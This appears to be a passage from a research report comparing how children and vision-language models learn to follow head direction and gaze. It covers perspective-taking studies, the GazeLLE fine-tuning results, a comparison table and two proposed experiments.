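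A study by Flavell and colleagues (1981) tested both levels with the same materials. A picture of a turtle lay flat on a table between the child and the experimenter. Three-year-olds generally knew whether the experimenter could see the turtle, but were often wrong about whether it looked upright or upside down to her. Children can usually answer this second question correctly at age 4 or 5. The question involves the same geometry as FlipSet's intended answer, but without FlipSet's confusion about whether the card stands upright.

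These revisions are a reason to be cautious about CoreCognition's comparison of VLMs with stages of child development. The age at which children pass a task depends on its wording, its materials and the precision it requires, so a benchmark question may be easier or harder than an infant experiment that tests the same concept.

### How the comparison with models stands

| | Children | Models tested | How well established |
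|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cue | Head turns, from about 3 months | Head direction, often misread | Measured in both, with different tests |
| Feedback | Objects, responsive partners, their own actions | Mostly text, or labelled targets in fine-tuning | The difference is real, but its effect is a conjecture |
| Data | Moving people, usually with hands in view | Largely pictures and text from the internet | Nobody has compared how often head and eyes conflict |
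| Change with experience | From chance at 3 years to nearly adult level at 6, on small angles | GazeLLE rose from 16% to 34% on incongruent photographs | Measured in both, but the scores are not comparable |

The shared starting point is the best-supported similarity between children and VLMs, but the two were tested with different kinds of photographs. In those used by Doherty and colleagues, the man's head faced forward, toward none of the four objects. In the incongruent photographs for VLMs, the head points at a wrong object. A 3-year-old who passes the first kind of test might still choose the wrong object in the second.

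Despite this similarity, children and models may prefer the head for different reasons. Infants see a live head move, and its movement alone may attract their attention. VLMs receive a still picture, where the head's advantage comes from its size and whatever they learned in training.

Feedback may explain why children improve, but the evidence from models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models struggle because internet data lacks social feedback. Yet their GazeLLE model partly overcame its difficulty with incongruent photographs after fine-tuning on labelled targets alone, without a partner or any action of its own. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 of 50 passes through the training set, which contained about 500 incongruent photographs if their share was the same as in the test set.

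Interaction doesn't guarantee a general skill either. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues rewarded models for moving blocks, and the models transferred little of what they learned, though their feedback was far less varied than a child's.

Two experiments would make the comparison more direct. Researchers could ask children aged 2 to 6 the question about the man at the table, using the same congruent and incongruent photographs, to find out when they stop choosing the object his head faces. They could also train one model on videos in which hands reveal the target and another on the same videos with the moments of contact removed. If only the first model learned to follow the eyes when the head stayed still, that would support the idea that a learner can pick up gaze following by watching hands.
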